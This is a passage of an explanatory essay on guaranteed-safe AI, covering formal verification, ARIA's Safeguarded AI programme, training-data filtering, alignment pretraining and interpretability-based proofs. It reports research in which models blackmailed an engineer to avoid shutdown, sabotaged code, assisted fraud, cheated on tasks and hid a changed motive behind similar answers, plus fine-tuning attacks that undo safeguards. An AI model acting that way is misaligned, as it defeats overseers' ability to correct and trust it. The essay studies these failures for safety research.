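A claim about pixels covers only one component, so to say that an AI system will not cause harm, engineers also need a description of what its outputs do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, proposes a framework with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

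A water tank shows how the parts fit together. The tank holds 100 litres, and a neural network opens and closes its drain.

- **World model:** Between 0 and 3 litres flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 5.
- **Specification:** The level never rises above 100 litres.
- **Design:** Once a minute a small program reads the level. If it is 97 or more, the program opens the drain for that minute. Otherwise, the network decides.

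If the level is below 97 litres, it can rise by at most 3 in the next minute, so it stays below 100. If it is between 97 and 100, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 2. A tank that starts below 97 litres therefore never overflows, whatever the network does.

Nobody has to inspect the network or know how it was trained. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a similar design, in which a monitor can hand control from the main controller to a backup and engineers certify the combination. Such a design is correct by construction, but the proof covers only the small program around the network.

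The proof fails if a pipe bursts and 8 litres flow in each minute, or if the drain jams. The proof also doesn't rule out the network emptying the tank, because the specification doesn't cover that. Both weaknesses are easy to see and repair here, but larger world models have many more places where they could go unnoticed.

Sometimes engineers want to prove something about the network's own control, without relying on a simple backup. Ammann's programme aims to do this with *neural certificates*. The standard example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system runs and so shows that the system settles down. The expression that shrank at every step of Astrée's digital filter is a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, an AI can search for a suitable quantity, and a much simpler checker can confirm that it falls.

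The idea had wide support among researchers by 2025. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities published that year, includes guaranteed safety by design. Seshia and colleagues had already listed correct-by-construction design as one of five challenges for verified AI. They wanted engineers to derive the training data, network structure and training method from the specification, and presented this as an open research problem.

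### ARIA's change of direction

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has committed £59 million to it. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

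ARIA has since given up part of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand that would have funded a team to develop the machine-learning side of the system. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he probably would not have selected any of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities. The money went to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks, although the first-phase projects continued.

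Ammann wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call that offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams will use AI to build security-critical software, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall.

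ARIA's programme began by trying to put guarantees on AI systems and now mainly uses AI to put guarantees on other software. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and did not report that the original method had failed. The change is therefore weak evidence against premise 4, but the programme will also produce less evidence for the premise than its founders intended. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to make advanced systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

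### The missing specification

The main objection to all these programmes is that nobody has a formal specification of alignment, or a faithful model of the world in which to prove that a system meets one. Seshia and colleagues raised much of this objection themselves. They asked how to specify a component that distinguishes people from other objects, and wrote that specifying some AI components may be impossible. They also doubted that anyone could list every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic, let alone model how each might change.

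A modeller can cover everything that might happen by assuming very little, but may then be unable to prove safety. If a traffic model lets every other car swerve at any moment, no journey will be provably safe. If it assumes that drivers stay in their lanes, a proof may be possible, but it won't apply when a driver leaves their lane. Engineers who verify device drivers rarely face this choice, because the interface between a device driver and the rest of the computer is well defined.

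Seshia and colleagues answer that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system, and that this is often easier than specifying the learned part. For a self-driving car, they suggest requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like, but the car knows its distance from an object only through its sensors and the software that interprets them. If that software misses a pedestrian, the car may hit her while every distance it measures satisfies the requirement. Specifying the whole system therefore moves the problem of recognising people from the specification to the world model.

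They also propose that the system monitor the assumptions its proof depends on and respond when one fails. The water tank could have a meter on the inlet that sounds an alarm when more than 3 litres arrive in a minute. This works if the failure can be measured and there is time to react.

Nayebi's scores have the same weakness. He defines truthfulness exactly for messages in a small logical language, where each statement is either true or false of the world. For present-day language models, he suggests measuring factual accuracy against retrieved documents. The theorem uses the exact definition, which is not what a developer would train on.

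Defenders of the programmes reply that a proof can be useful even if its specification doesn't cover all of alignment. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. A firewall with proven security properties would obstruct an AI attacker as much as a human one, and its designers would not need to know the attacker's goals. Ammann also accepts that once machines write the proofs, trust rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of her programme aims to help people write and audit them. Another part is about whose preferences they should reflect when people disagree about acceptable risks.

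The protection a narrow specification gives depends on how the system can do harm. A firewall or a tank has a boundary where a small program can block the dangerous event. An assistant that gives medical advice does harm through what a patient later decides to do, so a world model for it would have to predict that decision.

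## What training builds and what its makers can inspect

Developers of large AI models train them on examples and feedback that stand in for a formal specification of alignment. Großmann describes such training as an attempt to build an aligned system "by construction". Programmers use that phrase more strictly, for development in which every step comes with a proof that the specification still holds.

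### One refinement step and one gradient step

Consider a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input x by w. For x = 1 it should output 3, but w is currently 2, so it outputs 2. If we measure the error as the square of the difference, the error is 1. The training algorithm calculates that increasing w will reduce the error, and raises w to, say, 2.5, which cuts the error to 0.25. This change is called a *gradient step*. Suppose the specification also requires that the output never exceed 18 for any x from 0 to 8. With w at 2, the largest output was 16, but with w at 2.5 it is 20. The step reduced the error on the example but broke the specification, and the calculation would not reveal this.

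Here is that step beside one from the division program derived earlier:

| | Refinement step | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The loop body becomes r := r − b, then q := q + 1 | w goes from 2 to 2.5 |
| What the developer works out | a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0 are still true afterwards | The error on the sampled example falls from 1 to 0.25 |
| Inputs covered | Every a and b that meet the precondition | x = 1 |

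A developer could add the missing obligation by resetting w to 2.25 whenever a training step takes it higher. The output would then never exceed 18, and the limit on w would be an invariant, true at the start and after every step. The same method works on some real networks. If a ReLU network's weights are all zero or positive, raising an input can never lower its output. A bank could train such a network to estimate the risk of a loan, resetting any negative weight to zero after each step. The finished network would never rate an applicant as safer for having missed more payments, and this property would hold by construction in Dijkstra's sense, even though training chose the weights.

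Nobody knows of a comparable limit on a language model's weights that would make the model honest. Developers instead measure its error on sampled text, save copies of it (*checkpoints*) during training, test them, and change the data or the method when the results are bad. Training is therefore a search that relies on checking, and the developers' knowledge of the resulting model can be no better than their tests.

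*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at Anthropic. The researchers tested Claude, the company's AI model, in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

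But training on imitations of the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits, so it had mostly removed a symptom. The researchers then tried training on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of imitations, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The researchers found this better method only because they had a second test that they weren't training on. Even that test did not cover everything. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report four further kinds of failure in models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

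### Removing text from the training data

Before training, developers can choose what the model will read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed training text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the milder version, a small trained classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The researchers then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

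The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by *fine-tuning* them, or training them further on a smaller dataset, here 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models largely resisted this attack for 10,000 steps, while other researchers had needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

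Some of this is correct by construction. A program can check with certainty that no document in the filtered training set contains two terms from the blocklist. But the developer wants a guarantee about the model, and no theorem derives one from this fact about the data. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

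The assurance about the model therefore came from tests, which had limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard four-choice benchmark, so they had to build stricter versions. They also point out that an attack gives only a lower bound on what a better attacker could do, and that the 10,000 steps in theirs, which took about 17 hours on two processors, isn't many in absolute terms. A filtered model could also still use the missing knowledge if somebody put a relevant passage in its prompt, as a search tool might.

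Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was about 30 instead of 7,000. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models. The 7,000 figure is uncertain, however, because the models they trained span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so it seems to depend on extending a trend line below the smallest of them.

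O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. Most of what people mean by alignment concerns tendencies.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can influence a model's tendencies by adding text to its training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about dangerous AI, and in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes them behave worse. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI, then gave each one thousands of short scenarios with a choice between an acceptable and an unacceptable action.

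| What the model read about AI | Unacceptable choices |
|---|---|
| The usual mixture from the internet | 45% |
| Almost nothing | 31% |
| The usual mixture, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| The usual mixture, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

The added stories made up about 1 per cent of the training data. They closely matched the questions, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about each scenario. So the researchers also wrote 1,503 questions from textbooks, generated no stories about them, and found that the rate still fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though the method lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over hours of work, and the researchers warn against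 treating the method as enough to make a system safe.

Later experiments on larger models gave mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes adding the same kind of stories to a model the size of o4-mini between its main training and its reasoning training. Stories of good and bad behaviour produced a clear difference only on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. When the model acted as an agent, the differences averaged out to zero. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on stories of well-behaved AI, and OpenAI had no good explanation.

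Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, combined with stories of AI acting admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail in their test from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind lasted through later training. The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show how little anyone can predict about such a method without trying it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on about 200 million tokens of documents did not stop a 70-billion-weight model from becoming broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat on its tasks.

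*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether later training preserves what earlier training put in. The researchers invented a world in which a model sends out trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later differed, these models followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

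Here 2 per cent of the data in the last stage reversed the effect of 190 million tokens. A refinement step could not have undone earlier steps in this way. Questioning the model would not have exposed the change either, because both models gave similar answers about the charter and about their preference for rules over profit. Baines and colleagues note that the methods used inside leading companies may differ from theirs.

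Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the same fine-tuning can give two models different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. The fine-tuning examples alone therefore don't determine which values a model learns, much as different programs can pass the same few tests.

### What the makers of a network hold

These results are evidence against describing present-day training as a form of construction. They don't show that checking is hopeless, because the people who trained the network have much more information and control than the checker in Rice's theorem. They chose the network's architecture, have its training data and checkpoints, and can change any of these and train again.

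In the ship experiment, someone who could only talk to the two finished models would have struggled to tell them apart, but a developer who compared the two training sets would find the 164 altered examples at once. A developer can also build a network to be easier to examine. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to confine knowledge with both good and harmful uses to particular modules of a language model, so that its operator can switch those modules off. The operator would still have to test whether the rest of the network had picked up the same knowledge.

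### Proofs that use an explanation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what procedure it has learned. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues showed how to turn such an explanation into a proof. They trained very small transformers to read a short list of numbers and output the largest. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, but the proof needs a separate check for each list.

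An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. The network pays more attention to larger numbers, then copies whichever number received the most attention. Once a verifier has confirmed this in the weights, it can group lists instead of trying every one. For example, it can group lists that share the same largest number, next-largest number and last number, which leaves at most 64³ groups, about 262,000. It then calculates the worst case for each group. If the network is right in that case, it is right for the whole group.

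Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding led to better guarantees. This suggests scoring an explanation by how short a proof it supports and how much that proof guarantees.

They also identified the main obstacle, which is that a trained network follows its procedure only approximately, with small, patternless deviations in its weights. A short proof can't cover each deviation separately, so it has to assume that they all push in the wrong direction at once, and these pessimistic assumptions compound from one part of the network to the next. Interval bounds are too wide for the same reason.

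Later work extended the method to slightly harder tasks. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how one layer of a network that adds numbers on a clock face approximates the area under a curve. These networks are at least thousands of times smaller than a modern language model, and a person can specify each network's task in one line. A proof about a trained network can be much shorter than a list of its inputs, but nobody has found such a proof for a network that does anything useful.

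### Whether there is always a reason

Some networks may behave well for no reason that anyone could write down briefly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has tried to make precise the hope that such a reason exists. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. In February 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC published a version of this idea about circuits.

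A *reversible circuit* maps each string of bits to a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. If a circuit shuffled the 30-bit strings at random, each of those million would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming a string that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of no cases at all is less than 1 in 10^400. If a circuit had none, we would suspect that somebody had designed it that way.

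The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that circuits with this property, for strings of any length, always have a short reason for it. Formally, it posits a fast verifier that receives a circuit and a short piece of advice. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the verifier accept it, while 99 per cent of random circuits have none. The advice is like the certificate held by the person who multiplied two primes together, but it can be weaker than a proof, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the verifier never made this mistake, every true statement of this kind would have a short proof, and most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

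If something similar is true of trained networks, a network that behaved acceptably on an astronomical number of inputs would do so for a reason that a fast program could recognise. Nobody has proved the conjecture, even for circuits. Even a proof would show only that the advice exists, and finding it could be very hard. ARC hopes that developers might learn the explanation alongside the network, updating it as each gradient step changes the weights, but this is still a research plan. It would bring training close to Dijkstra's recommendation to develop a program together with the reason it is correct.

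### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also make networks easier to explain by training them with fewer connections. In most networks, every node in one layer connects to every node in the next. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to train transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each gradient step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. The number of connections is therefore an invariant of their training, like the cap on w, although it limits the network's form, not its behaviour.

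They trained these models on Python code and looked for the parts that carry out simple tasks. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, an early node responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network uses the first node to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow the whole procedure. On average, the parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

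Reading another model's network also let the researchers predict a mistake. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long enough text would dilute the average and make the model close the list with too few brackets, and it did. A tester might have taken a long time to find such an input.

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They checked their explanations by disabling the rest of the network and seeing whether the task still worked, so they too relied on testing. A readable network should make a proof like Gross's easier to find, because it has fewer stray weights to bound.

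### Großmann's doubts and the best reply

Großmann's preprint, released in November 2026, rejects both building and checking. His case against building concerns training methods that produce no proof. He points out that as a model scores higher on an imperfect substitute for what people want, its performance on the real goal can improve at first and then get worse. A system can also behave well during training for the wrong reasons. The ship experiment supports him, since the model learned a motive that its examples didn't distinguish from another.

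He cites another worst-case result against checking, a recent proof by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. In the hardest cases, a verifier needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He thinks worst-case analysis is right for general guarantees, because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too.

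The best reply is that "worst case" means two different things here. A guarantee about one network must cover the worst *input* to that network, while the hardness results concern the worst *network* anyone could give a verifier. For example, the program that drains the water tank has to handle every possible inflow, yet its proof takes two lines. A developer needs a proof for only one network, and may choose or retrain that network until the proof is short. Großmann's conclusion would be right if no useful network had a short proof. The complexity results don't show this, and the small successes of Gross and Gao don't rule it out.

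His argument is stronger for rare failures. If a system fails once in 10 million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about ten times a day. To be 95 per cent confident from random tests alone that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, developers would need about 30 million tests without a failure, using the same mix of inputs that users will send. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, then working with ARC, looked for ways to estimate such rare events in small language models with less computation. Methods that used the weights did better than plain sampling, but they gave estimates rather than bounds.

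Großmann's remaining objection is that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups of them, so the problem would remain even if every individual system were proven aligned. He cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that Anthropic had trained to follow Claude's constitution. Teams of these models met business goals better than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring and institutions that can recover quickly from harm. He acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites established that the individual models were aligned before they began working together.
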